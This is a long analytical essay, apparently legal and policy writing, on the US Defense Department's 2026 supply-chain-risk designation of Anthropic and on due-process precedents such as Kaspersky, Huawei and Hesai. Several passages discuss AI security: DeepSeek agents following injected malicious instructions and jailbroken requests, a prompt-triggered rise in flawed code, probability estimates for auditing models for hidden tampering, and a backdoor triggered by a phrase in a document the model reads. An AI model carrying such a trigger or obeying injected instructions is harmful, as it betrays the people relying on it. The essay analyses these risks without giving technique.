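In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published a comparison of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions inserted into their tasks. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models.

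These are good grounds for keeping a model out of sensitive systems, and the Center could establish them without proving anything about the company's motives. It did not find a backdoor, and a model that is easy to hijack may just be poorly defended.

Even a suspicious pattern can leave the cause open. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious flaws about 19% of the time in ordinary tests, and about 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line than a deliberate political trigger. An official could not prove sabotage with this result, but could easily decide against using the model for a power station.

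The same method would suit Anthropic's case. The Center has had a testing agreement with the company since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The Department could have asked the Center to run Claude and its likely replacements through the same military tasks and the same search for hidden restrictions. If Claude had done worse, the Department would have had evidence about Claude, not just about AI in general.

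### An invented audit

Made-up numbers help in judging an audit result. Suppose that 1% of models from vendors like Anthropic contain deliberate tampering, and that an audit flags 60% of the tampered models and 5% of the untampered ones.

Out of 10,000 such models, 100 are tampered with. The audit flags 60 of these and passes 40. It also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 untampered models and passes the other 9,405. In total, it passes 9,445 models, of which 40, or about 0.4%, are tampered with. It flags 555, of which 60, or about 11%, are tampered with. Most alarms are false because untampered models are so much more common.

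| | Before the audit | After a clean audit | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vendor | 1% | 0.4% | 11% | 59% |
| Vendor with specific grounds for suspicion | 10% | 4.5% | 57% | 94% |

Both 0.4% and 11% fall far short of a preponderance of the evidence, so an official could not debar an ordinary vendor on the basis of one alarm. A second alarm would raise the figure above 50%, but only if the two audits could not both be wrong for the same reason. Running the same flawed test twice would prove very little.

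It is less clear whether the alarm would justify suspension, because the standard for suspension, adequate evidence, isn't defined as a probability. The D.C. Circuit compared it to probable cause, which the Supreme Court has always refused to express as a percentage. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men in it, none of whom would say whose it was, and the Court allowed the arrest of one of them. That suggests a probability of about one in three can be enough. Eleven per cent looks too low, and the regulation also requires a reasonable belief that a particular act occurred, which an unexplained alarm does not support. The alarm would clearly justify holding back the new version while engineers investigated.

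Both statutes allow a supply chain designation on the basis of a "risk" without saying how large it must be. An 11% chance of tampering in a weapons system would satisfy almost any judge. Even 0.4% is a risk in the everyday sense, and an official may reasonably want to avoid it if the possible harm is terrible enough. The harder requirement to meet is that exclusion be necessary to reduce the risk. On these figures, a Department that replaced an audited model at 0.4% with an unaudited rival at 1% would be less safe.

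Non-renewal needs no figure at all.

The 60% detection rate is the least reliable number in the example. If a trigger were carefully hidden, the audit might catch only one tampered model in ten. A clean result would then lower the estimated chance of tampering only from 1% to about 0.9%, and an alarm would raise it to about 2%. With tests that weak, the final estimate depends almost entirely on the one officials started with, which is the more defensible version of the government's argument about trust.

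### If every model is equally opaque

The government had conceded that opacity alone cannot single out Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, told Judge Lin that neither can a developer's privileged access to its models, since every frontier AI company has it. The government can accept both points and still say that opacity matters. Trust in the seller matters far more when a buyer cannot take the product apart, because it is then most of the buyer's protection, and even a modest difference between two vendors becomes important. In the bottom row of the table, a vendor that starts at 10% is still at 4.5% after a clean audit, well above an unaudited rival at 1%. Replacing that vendor with the rival would reduce the risk, even though both models are equally hard to inspect.

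The outcome therefore depends on what could move a vendor from the top row to the bottom one. The general law of evidence supports the government on one point, that motive is relevant. Investigators ask who had a reason to commit a crime, and in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not stop a court from using a person's words as evidence of intent. Harlow relied on the same principle at the July hearing. But the words must still make the suspected act more likely, and motive usually supports other evidence rather than proving the act by itself.

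When Judge Lin pressed Harlow for facts specific to Anthropic, Harlow named the company's refusal to allow all lawful uses, the executive's question about a military operation, the company's decision to take the dispute to the press, and Amodei's internal message attacking the Department's leadership.

The refusal is poor evidence of secret sabotage. Mongan argued that a saboteur would have agreed to anything and then done the damage quietly. This reasoning is sound because an honest vendor is more likely than a covert enemy to refuse openly, so the refusal should slightly lower the estimated probability of hidden tampering. But it raises the probability that the next version will openly decline the same tasks, which is the harm the D.C. Circuit majority had in mind.

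The question about the operation is harder to weigh because it is not in the public record. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court noted press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the use of its technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Judge Lin asked Harlow whether the Anthropic executive might only have wondered if Claude was suited to the job. Harlow said that the record ruled this out, and that the prime contractor had been alarmed too. Lin concluded in August that the record did not show what the concern had been. If the executive did object on moral grounds, the Department learned that people at Anthropic cared how the military used Claude, which was already clear from the company's policy.

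The quarrel in the press and the internal message show bad relations. People are more likely to sabotage those they are angry with, so this evidence deserves some weight, though not much. Much of the anger also followed the government's own actions. Amodei wrote his message hours after the president and Hegseth had denounced the company. If an agency could count a vendor's reaction to punishment as grounds for the punishment, it would always have grounds.

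Anthropic's incentives mostly weigh against sabotage. A company caught poisoning a military model would face prosecution, lose its government business and frighten its commercial customers, and it would need the engineers who did the work to keep quiet. The Department would have to believe that Anthropic would risk all of that over two uses the Department said it did not intend. A supplier answerable to a hostile state has different incentives, because that state can order sabotage and protect the people who carry it out.

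A fair comparison also has to include the other vendors. In May 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the instructions behind its chatbot Grok, which then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Two months later the Department gave xAI an award of up to $200 million, the same ceiling as Anthropic's. The situations differ because xAI was running a public service that it could alter at any moment, while Anthropic cannot reach Claude on the Department's systems. Still, somebody inside xAI had altered a product without permission, and the Department had no evidence of anything comparable at Anthropic.

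People at other AI companies also hold opinions like Anthropic's. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Signing it does not suggest that any of them would tamper with a product. But if a moral objection to autonomous weapons makes a developer dangerous, the Department would also have to worry about staff at the companies replacing Claude, since only their employers signed the clause.

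The Department's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to prepare a risk assessment before any Section 3252 designation. That office was a better source of evidence about intent than the Department's negotiators, because it could look into foreign pressure, suspicious insiders or false statements about training, any of which would distinguish one vendor from the rest. Michael prepared the assessment himself, explaining that his office had taken over this work for AI, and Judge Lin held that this broke the Department's rules.

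How officials acted is also evidence of how seriously they took the danger. Judge Lin inferred that officials who kept dealing with Anthropic did not really fear sabotage. That is too quick for the versions already installed, which the Department was still phasing out in July, because someone who fears only a sabotaged update can sensibly keep using a model that cannot change. The inference is much stronger for Mythos, a new model trained by the same people at the same company, and so the kind of product the Department said it could not trust. When asked in July whether agencies had expanded their use of Claude, Harlow objected that the answer was confidential and outside the record.

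## Whether the vendor must be heard first

Michael dropped his claim that Anthropic could disable Claude only three weeks after Hegseth signed the designation. Anthropic could have corrected him before the signing if the Department had shown it his memorandum. The Fifth Amendment may have required the Department to do so, because it forbids the government from depriving a person of liberty or property without due process of law. Section 4713 also has rules on notifying the vendor, while Section 3252 has none.

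### When a label gives a company the right to a hearing

A court first asks whether the government has taken away something the Constitution protects. If it has not, the Constitution does not require a hearing, however unfair the decision. Corporations count as persons for this purpose, but a vendor will have difficulty showing such a loss because nobody has a right to a government contract.

Damage to reputation alone does not give someone a constitutional right to a hearing. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police in Louisville, Kentucky, had given shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man no court had convicted. The Supreme Court held that he had no due process claim because the flyer left his legal position unchanged. It contrasted his case with *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief had posted notices in liquor shops naming a woman and forbidding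 anyone to sell her alcohol for a year. The notices humiliated her and also took away a right that other adults had, so officials should have heard her first.

Stigma-plus grew out of the contrast between these cases. For a vendor, the "plus" is usually the right to be considered for government contracts on the same terms as everyone else. A company loses that legal status when officials bar it from competing, whereas losing a competition takes away nothing it owned.

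The D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) applied this to the Department's annual list of "Chinese military companies". Hesai makes lidar sensors, which map a vehicle's surroundings in three dimensions. Federal law bars the Department and the Department of Homeland Security from contracting with any listed company. The government argued that Hesai had not named any contract it wanted and could not get. All three judges answered that being barred from competing was itself the injury, noting that nobody in *Constantineau* had asked whether the woman planned to buy alcohol.

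A company can also qualify for due process protection without a formal bar if the stigma largely shuts it out of its trade, as happened to Old Dominion Dairy, which sold almost entirely to the military. DJI, a Chinese drone maker on the same list as Hesai, relied only on this argument and lost four days before Hesai won. The D.C. Circuit accepted in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the label might have cost DJI some business, but DJI sold drones worldwide and by its own account still led the market. Its brief mentioned that the Department could not buy from it but did not argue that this was enough, so the court refused to consider the point. The label had the same legal effects for both companies, so DJI may have lost the due process claim only because of how its lawyers framed it.

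The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Anthropic's loss of eligibility for a category of contracts, together with the official description of it as an "adversary", was enough to support its claim that it should have been heard first. The government argued that Anthropic's reputation could not have suffered much, since its revenue had grown in the spring. Judge Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction was in force at the time. She did not decide whether the measures had also shut the company out of its trade, which would have been harder to prove for a business with so many private customers.

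### Weighing the value of a hearing

Once a company has a protected interest, the next step is to decide how much of a hearing it should get and when. The usual method comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Social Security Administration had stopped a man's disability payments without holding a hearing. The Supreme Court told judges to weigh three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
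- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far extra steps would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra steps

The Court ruled that the government could stop Eldridge's payments before giving him a full oral hearing. But officials had already told him their tentative conclusion, summarised the evidence, opened the file to him and invited a written reply, which is much of what Anthropic says it never got.

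When an agency labels a large vendor a security risk, the stakes are very high for both sides. Anthropic stood to lose billions of dollars, and the Department was worried about weapons and intelligence systems. If a judge weighs these interests in the abstract, the result mostly reflects how much the judge cares about each. The balance therefore depends largely on the risk of a mistake and the burden of preventing it, which a court can examine in detail.

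The Department's procedure had led it to make a main technical claim that was wrong. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" this misunderstanding. Correcting it would also have taken little effort, since the memorandum was only four pages long and the government later filed the whole record on the public docket. Michael and Amodei were exchanging draft contract language that same week, so Michael could have attached the memorandum to an email.

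### What courts required for earlier security labels

The D.C. Circuit developed the rules for security labels in terrorism cases. Under a 1996 law, the State Department can designate a group as a foreign terrorist organisation. Designation makes it a crime to give the group material support and allows the Treasury to freeze its funds.

The State Department designated two linked Iranian opposition groups without warning them, and in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001) it argued that national security and the sensitivity of its evidence justified hearing from them only afterwards. The court agreed that the department could keep classified evidence secret, but did not see how telling the groups about the planned designation would damage foreign policy. It required the Secretary of State to warn them first, give them the unclassified evidence she meant to rely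 on and accept at least a written reply. She could postpone these steps only by showing a "particularized need", a reason specific to the case.

The judges admitted that they had no reason to think the groups could have changed the Secretary's mind. They ordered the procedure anyway, because without it they could not presume that the groups would have failed. They also found that the Secretary had complied with the statute, so an agency can follow a statute's procedure and still violate the Constitution.

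One of the groups, the People's Mojahedin, later asked the State Department to take it off the list, saying it had given up violence. It submitted evidence but saw the unclassified part of the government's file only after the Secretary had refused. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that the group should have had a chance to rebut that material before the decision became final. As in 2001, the court left the designation in force while the State Department repeated the process.

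*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) applied the same rules to a business deal. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy training range. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, investigated, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls did not need to show stigma-plus because it already owned the property. It had presented its case to the committee, but officials never showed Ralls the evidence against it. The D.C. Circuit held that due process entitled Ralls to see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it.

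*Ralls* matters for Anthropic because it shows that a company can talk to the government without getting a chance to answer the government's case. The company may spend months in meetings without learning which claim it needs to rebut.

The next case was *Hesai*. The Department first listed the company in January 2024. After Hesai sued, the Department withdrew the listing that October and immediately relisted the company for partly new reasons, without first showing it the unclassified evidence. The government argued that companies given advance notice might move assets or conceal ownership to hide their ties to the Chinese government. The judges replied that the government had not explained how this would happen in Hesai's case. Hesai was publicly traded and already knew that the Department was interested in it, so it would have learned little from a warning about the relisting.

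The court compared this with *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), in which officials seized a yacht without notice. An owner warned of the seizure could have sailed the yacht away, whereas the Department could list Hesai whatever the company did in the meantime.

### What Anthropic knew, and when

The government's best evidence that Anthropic had fair warning is the meeting of 24 February, where Hegseth told the company's leaders what he would do, when, and how they could prevent it. Few companies on the Chinese list got such a clear warning.

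But he was asking Anthropic to accept a contract term, not to answer an accusation. He did not complain about Claude's security, and Michael did not write the memorandum until 2 March, so Anthropic had no accusation of sabotage to rebut when it refused the term on 26 February. Judge Lin similarly found that the company knew the government objected to its terms but had no chance to contest the exclusion or the facts behind it.

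There was no procedure before or after the posts of 27 February. The letter Anthropic received on 4 March gave it 30 days to seek reconsideration, but the exclusion had already begun. Anthropic got the documents recording the decision only after it sued on 9 March.

In the California case, the government argued that it was enough for the vendor to be able to ask for reconsideration or go to court afterwards. Judge Lin thought this would be adequate only if the Department had a strong reason for acting before hearing the vendor, and she saw no emergency.

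In her view, many designations under Section 3252 would be constitutional without a prior hearing, because the government had shown an urgent need, the target was a foreign actor without due process rights, or the target was a hostile party that did not rely significantly on federal contracts.

The exception for urgent need is well established. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit allowed the Treasury to freeze an Oregon charity's money without warning, because the charity could otherwise have moved it. The court found faults elsewhere in the procedure, including poor notice of the reasons, but let the designation stand because it was confident that a better procedure would not have changed the result. That ruling would help the government in any appeal from Judge Lin's judgment.

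The exception for foreign actors does not cover all of them. The D.C. Circuit gave the Iranian groups due process rights because they had a presence in the United States, and it has now ruled for Hesai, a Chinese company with an American subsidiary. A foreign AI developer with an American office could probably demand a hearing too.

The exception for hostile parties is the weakest of the three, because hostility is often the accusation the company wants to contest. Michael had called Anthropic hostile. If that had been enough, an official could have denied a company a hearing just by calling it hostile. Judge Lin reduced this risk by applying the exception only to parties that do little federal work, and Anthropic did a great deal.

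### Notice and urgency under Section 4713

Section 4713 requires an agency to give the vendor a chance to respond before deciding whether to exclude it. The agency must tell the vendor that officials have recommended exclusion and share the information behind the recommendation, as far as security and law enforcement allow. The vendor then has 30 days to argue against the recommendation.

If the agency head postpones these steps because of an urgent national security interest, the agency must still complete them as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency. Hegseth relied on this exception, doing so "in a single conclusory sentence" according to the rehearing petition, as reported by Bot Mutiny.

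When the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the designation in April, it counted the meaning of urgency among the case's "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In September the majority avoided ruling on whether Hegseth had met the standard. It held that any error was harmless because the Department had sent Anthropic a supplemental notice with its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as writing that the company had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could "no longer show prejudice" from the lack of an earlier one.

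The Department issued its supplemental notice on 19 March, which the D.C. Circuit docket shows was also the government's deadline for responding to Anthropic's emergency motion. This may be a coincidence, but the timing reflects poorly on the Department, which produced its reasons on the day its lawyers had to defend them, more than two weeks after the exclusion took effect.

Anthropic then filed a second petition in case the refusal of 3 June counted as a separate decision that it had to challenge (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court combined the two petitions and rejected both.

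On the separate constitutional claim, the D.C. Circuit majority held that the need to move quickly allowed the Department to exclude Anthropic before hearing from it. The majority found that the Department satisfied due process because it "promptly notified" the company and then gave it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion.

### Whether the two D.C. Circuit rulings fit together

The majority could not reject *Hesai*, because a three-judge panel must follow earlier rulings of the same court unless the full court or the Supreme Court overrules them. The judges also had time to consider it. On 19 August, the day after *Hesai*, Anthropic sent them a letter about new authority, almost certainly that ruling, and the government replied a week later. The decisions therefore have to rest on a difference between the two cases.

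| | Hesai | Anthropic, under Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | A previous listing, which the Department had withdrawn | A threat of designation, tied to a contract term |
| Government's reason for acting first | The company might hide its ties to the Chinese government | An urgent national security interest |
| When the company saw the evidence | After the decision was final | Sixteen days after the decision |
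| What the Secretary did with its reply | The opinion mentions no reconsideration | Considered it and refused to change the decision |
| Court's conclusion | Due process violated, and the error was not harmless | No due process violation, and any breach of the statute was harmless |

The rulings on harmless error can be reconciled. The courts in *Hesai* and the terrorism cases did not know what would have happened if the government had considered a reply. In Anthropic's case, the majority knew, because the Secretary had received a reply and rejected it. An order to hear the company would probably have produced the same letter. The majority also applied harmless error only to a breach of the statute, whereas the panel in *Hesai* was deciding whether to excuse a breach of the Constitution.

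A reply before a decision may be worth more than the same reply afterwards. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), about a school security guard dismissed over a statement on his job application, the Supreme Court reasoned that an employee's only real chance to persuade the decision-maker is likely to come before the dismissal takes effect. By the time Hegseth refused to reconsider, he had publicly declared his decision final and his lawyers had been defending it for almost three months. The government had even given up the memorandum's main technical claim, about a shutdown, without any effect on the outcome. That claim may never have mattered much to Hegseth, in which case the missing hearing was harmless. It is equally possible that nothing Anthropic said could have moved him once he had committed himself in public.

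The rulings are much harder to reconcile on timing, because *Hesai* requires a company-specific reason for haste. The majority had facts specific to Anthropic, including Claude's earlier refusals and the argument over the overseas operation. These help explain why the Department distrusted the company, but not why it could not wait 30 days. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention dated from 2025, and the Department was still negotiating with Anthropic on the morning it delivered the designation.

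A narrower reading of the September ruling would fit better. Judges might accept less explanation when an agency removes a product from systems in use during a war than when it adds a company to an annual list. In April, the D.C. Circuit put heavy weight on the active military conflict, and *Hesai* cites a case in which the "explosive" state of international relations justified closing a foreign mission without a prior hearing. But this reading would extend the exception to almost every military supplier in wartime, which is not what the court meant by a particularized need.

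Anthropic argues in its petition that an American supplier now gets "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". That is close to right about what the law requires on timing. It is less fair about what happened, because Anthropic saw the unclassified evidence within weeks, while the groups in the 2001 case had to win in court before they saw theirs. The full court could decide only whether the Department had to hear from Anthropic before it acted, and would not need to question the Department's judgment about Claude.

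### The risk of warning a saboteur

The most persuasive argument for acting before hearing from the vendor is that notice would warn a vendor that is planning sabotage. It could use a 30-day reply period to copy data, plant a fault or destroy the evidence. In wartime, soldiers might depend on its product throughout that month.

The argument for acting before hearing the vendor is strongest when the vendor still has access to the product. Suppose an agency uses a model that runs on the developer's own servers, and intelligence officers learn that a foreign government has recruited one of the developer's engineers. The engineer could alter the model overnight or read what officials type into it. The agency should cut the connection first and explain later, and a court applying *Mathews* would very probably agree.

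Anthropic had no such access to Claude on the Department's systems, and the Department could have refused to install a new version. A more worrying possibility is a backdoor already in the deployed model, which somebody could trigger by putting a particular phrase in a document that Claude later reads. Giving the vendor notice might prompt a saboteur to use it.

However, the Department had already warned the company. Hegseth threatened it in person on 24 February and denounced it publicly three days later. The Department then kept using Claude for months, which was dangerous if it feared that a warned vendor would trigger a hidden fault.

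The government can fairly answer that it kept using Claude because replacing it took time, not because it considered Claude safe. That is probably true, and it is why a hearing beforehand would have added little danger. A military that depends on a product will still need it for some time after the vendor learns it is losing the customer, whether the vendor learns this from a designation or from advance notice of one.

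A more ordinary risk of delay is that contractors might have built Claude into more products while the Department waited for a reply. The Department could have limited this by quietly telling them to pause new work with Claude and quietly declining to install new versions. A temporary pause without a public accusation carries much less stigma than a designation, so the company would have had a weaker claim to a hearing before the pause began. The standard stop-work order lasts up to 90 days, three times as long as the reply period in Section 4713.

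The harm from hearing a vendor too late is harder to repair. Three months passed between the designation and Hegseth's refusal to reconsider it. Even if he had changed his mind in June, Anthropic ordinarily could not have been compensated for the business it lost in the meantime, because courts reviewing an agency's decision can set it aside but generally cannot award damages.

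## What earlier exclusions of telecom and software vendors show

In 2017 the United States gave Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, a better chance to defend itself than it gave Anthropic in 2026. Officials announced their decision, invited a reply and answered it before agencies had to start removing the software. Governments have since excluded several other telecom and software vendors on security grounds. Officials did not publicly prove in any of the main cases that a vendor had built a backdoor. They relied mostly on a foreign government's legal power over the company, so these precedents help the Department only to the extent that their reasoning applies to a vendor not subject to such power.

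### Kaspersky

On 13 September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, issued a binding operational directive, a mandatory computer security order for civilian agencies. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (2017) gave agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky's products on their systems and 60 days to write a removal plan. They had to start removing the products after 90 days unless officials changed course. Kaspersky had 45 days from publication to respond, and the department promised a written decision by day 85.

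According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), Kaspersky got an extra week, filed a long rebuttal on 10 November and met officials on 29 November. Homeland Security obtained a report on Russian law from an American law professor and wrote about 18 pages answering Kaspersky's arguments. Duke confirmed the directive on 6 December, six days before agencies had to begin removing the software.

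This was far from an ideal hearing. Eugene Kaspersky, the company's founder, had written to Homeland Security in July offering information. Officials replied that they would be in touch, but he heard nothing more until the directive. In a press statement, Kaspersky Lab (2017) called the measure a "debarment" and said it rested on media reports and rumour. Even so, the company could answer the unclassified case against it while its software was still running on government computers, and nobody treated giving three months' notice to a suspected channel for Russian intelligence as too dangerous. The Department can fairly reply that the directive exempted national security systems, where waiting is riskier.

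Duke argued that antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and that Kaspersky's products sent users' data to servers in Russia or accessible from there. She also cited Russian law, which let the security services demand the company's help and intercept its traffic, some Kaspersky executives' ties to Russian intelligence, and the attacks Russia was already making on American government networks. She wrote that the risk existed whether or not anyone had yet misused the software. She had also seen classified evidence, but considered the unclassified material sufficient.

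Kaspersky Lab (2018) argued in a complaint that Homeland Security officials had told Congress they had no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach a government system. The closest thing to a public incident emerged in October 2017, when newspapers reported that Russian hackers had obtained National Security Agency files from a contractor's home computer that ran Kaspersky's software. The company acknowledged that its software had collected some of the agency's code from a computer in 2014, but said it had deleted the code and shared it with no one.

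Duke considered debarment and rejected it, because it would have left the installed software where it was and let resellers go on supplying it.

Congress then passed its own ban, Section 1634 of the annual defence authorisation act. The ban took effect in October 2018, covered every Kaspersky product and every agency, including those that run national security systems, and gave the company no way to respond. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person without a trial, and Kaspersky argued that the ban was one.

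The D.C. Circuit rejected Kaspersky's claim in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). Judge David Tatel reasoned that a burden becomes a punishment when it is so out of proportion to its stated purpose that the purpose looks like a pretext. Kaspersky had proposed several milder laws, including one with an expiry date, one that covered its software but not its services, and one that let it keep selling if it left Russia. Tatel thought each would either protect the government less or help the company very little. He wrote that Congress did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences".

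That sentence is the most useful one in these cases for the Department, because it allows the government to act on a prediction. But Tatel also stressed that the government had stopped only its own use of the software and that everyone else could still buy it. He called the ban "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". Hegseth, by contrast, ordered contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Tatel also noted that courts become suspicious when a law burdens "one among equals", but he found that this did not describe Kaspersky, which could not name another product as open to exploitation. In Anthropic's case, the Department has conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque model.

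No court decided whether the directive against Kaspersky was fair or its evidence sound. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the company's challenge to it because the statute would have kept the company out anyway. In the case against the statute, the judges used the congressional record only to establish what Congress had heard, not whether it was true. *Kaspersky* is therefore good authority that Congress is free to act on a risk, but it offers little support for the quality of any particular evidence.

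In 2024 the Commerce Department went further and barred Kaspersky from selling antivirus or cybersecurity products to anyone in the United States, according to *BOD 17-01*, a page kept by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The company had meanwhile moved much of its customers' data processing to Switzerland and opened centres where outsiders could inspect its source code, but it could not change Russia's legal power over it.

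### Huawei in American courts

In 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives finished a year-long investigation of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment, and its smaller rival ZTE. The committee concluded that neither company could be trusted to be free of foreign state influence, but it made no explicit finding of wrongdoing.

In 2018 Congress passed Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act. It bars agencies from buying systems that use Huawei or ZTE telecom equipment as an essential part or as critical technology, contracting with companies that use such systems, or spending grant money on them. Congress exempted equipment that can neither route traffic nor see its contents, delayed the restrictions by one or two years, and allowed waivers.

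Section 889's restriction on contractors is unusually broad. It depends on what a company uses, so it can lose a company a federal contract over equipment in an office that does no government work. In this respect Section 889 is closer to Hegseth's ban than either supply chain statute is. It differs from the ban in that Congress enacted it, gave contractors two years to prepare, and restricted the use of certain equipment rather than all dealings with Huawei.

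Huawei sued in Texas and lost in *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. United States of America* (2020), in which Judge Amos Mazzant closely followed *Kaspersky*. Huawei argued that Congress could have allowed equipment that passed independent security tests. The House committee had considered testing in 2012 and decided that an incomplete evaluation could create "a false sense of security". Mazzant accepted the committee's conclusion and added that Huawei had offered no evidence that testing had improved since.

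Here the court expected the vendor to show that testing would work, whereas Sections 3252 and 4713 require the official to rule out milder measures. Congress could reject testing based on an old report, but it did not give the Department the same freedom.

Huawei also pointed to hostile remarks by senators, one of whom had said the fitting punishment would be "the death penalty", meaning putting the company out of business in the United States. Mazzant was troubled by the remarks but held that a few legislators do not speak for the whole of Congress, which had passed something much narrower. This reasoning does not help Hegseth, because he signed the designations himself and his post is direct evidence of what he was thinking.

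The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, instead restricted the use of its subsidies, which total about $8 billion a year and mostly support phone and internet service in places that are expensive to serve. In November 2019 it barred recipients from spending the money on equipment from any company it designates a national security threat, and it made an initial designation of Huawei and ZTE. Huawei had 30 days after formal publication to comment. An FCC bureau issued the final designation in June 2020, and the full commission affirmed it that December.

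The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule in *Huawei Technologies USA v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021). Huawei argued that it should have had a hearing before the initial designation. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote for the court that an initial designation had no legal effect beyond possible harm to reputation, and that the comment period afterwards was itself the hearing. An agency that distrusts an AI vendor could follow the same procedure by publishing a provisional finding, hearing the vendor, and only then giving the finding legal force. The publicity would still hurt the vendor, but nobody would have to remove its products before it had a chance to respond.

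The FCC chose a rule covering the whole company over testing products one by one. It reasoned that testing is good at finding careless flaws but does little about equipment that a state has deliberately altered for later use, and that a company-wide rule was simpler for small carriers to follow. Duncan found the FCC's explanation for covering even harmless equipment good enough, "if just barely". He agreed with Huawei that the FCC had not answered its complaint that other suppliers also manufacture in China, but thought an answer would not have changed the rule.

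Duncan was equally lenient about the size of the threat. The FCC estimated that the rule would cost at most $960 million and calculated that it would pay for itself if it prevented a loss of 0.005% of national output. The agency had no hard evidence that the rule would prevent such a loss. Duncan held that it needed none, because such benefits are real but difficult to measure.

The ruling is limited as a precedent in two ways. Duncan relied partly on the *Chevron* doctrine of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which *Loper Bright* has since ended. He also treated Huawei's objections to its own designation as premature, so, as with Kaspersky, the court approved the system without deciding whether the evidence justified excluding the company.

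### China Telecom and Hikvision

A court did examine the evidence in *China Telecom (Americas) v. FCC* (2022). The company, the American arm of a Chinese state-owned carrier, had carried phone and data traffic in the United States for about 20 years. In April 2020 the FCC ordered it to explain why it should keep its licence. Both sides then argued in writing, and the FCC revoked the licence in October 2021.

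China Telecom wanted a live hearing with witnesses. The D.C. Circuit held that written submissions were enough, because the company had seen the unclassified case against it, had responded more than once and had identified no factual dispute that live testimony would help settle. The court upheld the revocation on the unclassified record alone. The Department could have met this modest standard with Anthropic in a few weeks.

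The FCC relied on China Telecom's ownership by the Chinese state and on its position inside American networks, which would let it monitor or misroute traffic. It also relied on the company's conduct after 2007, when China Telecom gave American security agencies written assurances, including promises about protecting customers' records. Officials concluded that it had broken some of these assurances and had given inaccurate accounts of where it kept the records. The company offered to accept stricter terms, but the FCC refused, reasoning that such agreements depend on a company reporting honestly on itself. The court found this reasonable.

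The Department could make the same argument about Anthropic, since a contract offers little protection against a company that intends to deceive. But China Telecom had a record of broken promises, and the Department identified no comparable breach by Anthropic. Some restrictions on an AI vendor also do not depend on its honesty. For example, the Department can decline to install a new version of Claude, but it could not have frozen a network that China Telecom ran.

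Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese-owned makers of surveillance cameras, won a partial victory at the D.C. Circuit in *Hikvision USA v. FCC* (2024). In March 2021 the FCC had put their products on its Covered List of communications equipment that threatens national security, and it later stopped approving new listed equipment for sale in the United States. Judge Pan, writing for the court, noted that the listing relied on a finding by Congress. The court held that Congress had endorsed the list by the time the approvals stopped, so the companies stayed on it.

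Section 889 covers Hikvision and Dahua cameras only for certain purposes, such as guarding government buildings or watching critical infrastructure. The FCC defined critical infrastructure to include whole sectors of the economy and anything connected to them, which would have blocked many ordinary uses. The D.C. Circuit found this definition too broad, set it aside and told the FCC to write a narrower one.

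The judges would not reconsider the listing, but they agreed with the companies that the FCC had extended it beyond what Congress wrote. Anthropic had similar results, with the Section 4713 designation surviving but not Hegseth's wider ban.

### Britain's attempt to check the equipment

Britain spent a decade testing Huawei's products before excluding them. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers examined the equipment it sold to British networks. The company paid for the centre and employed the staff, who held British security clearances and could read Huawei's source code. After a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, the government set up an oversight board in 2014 under a senior cybersecurity official.

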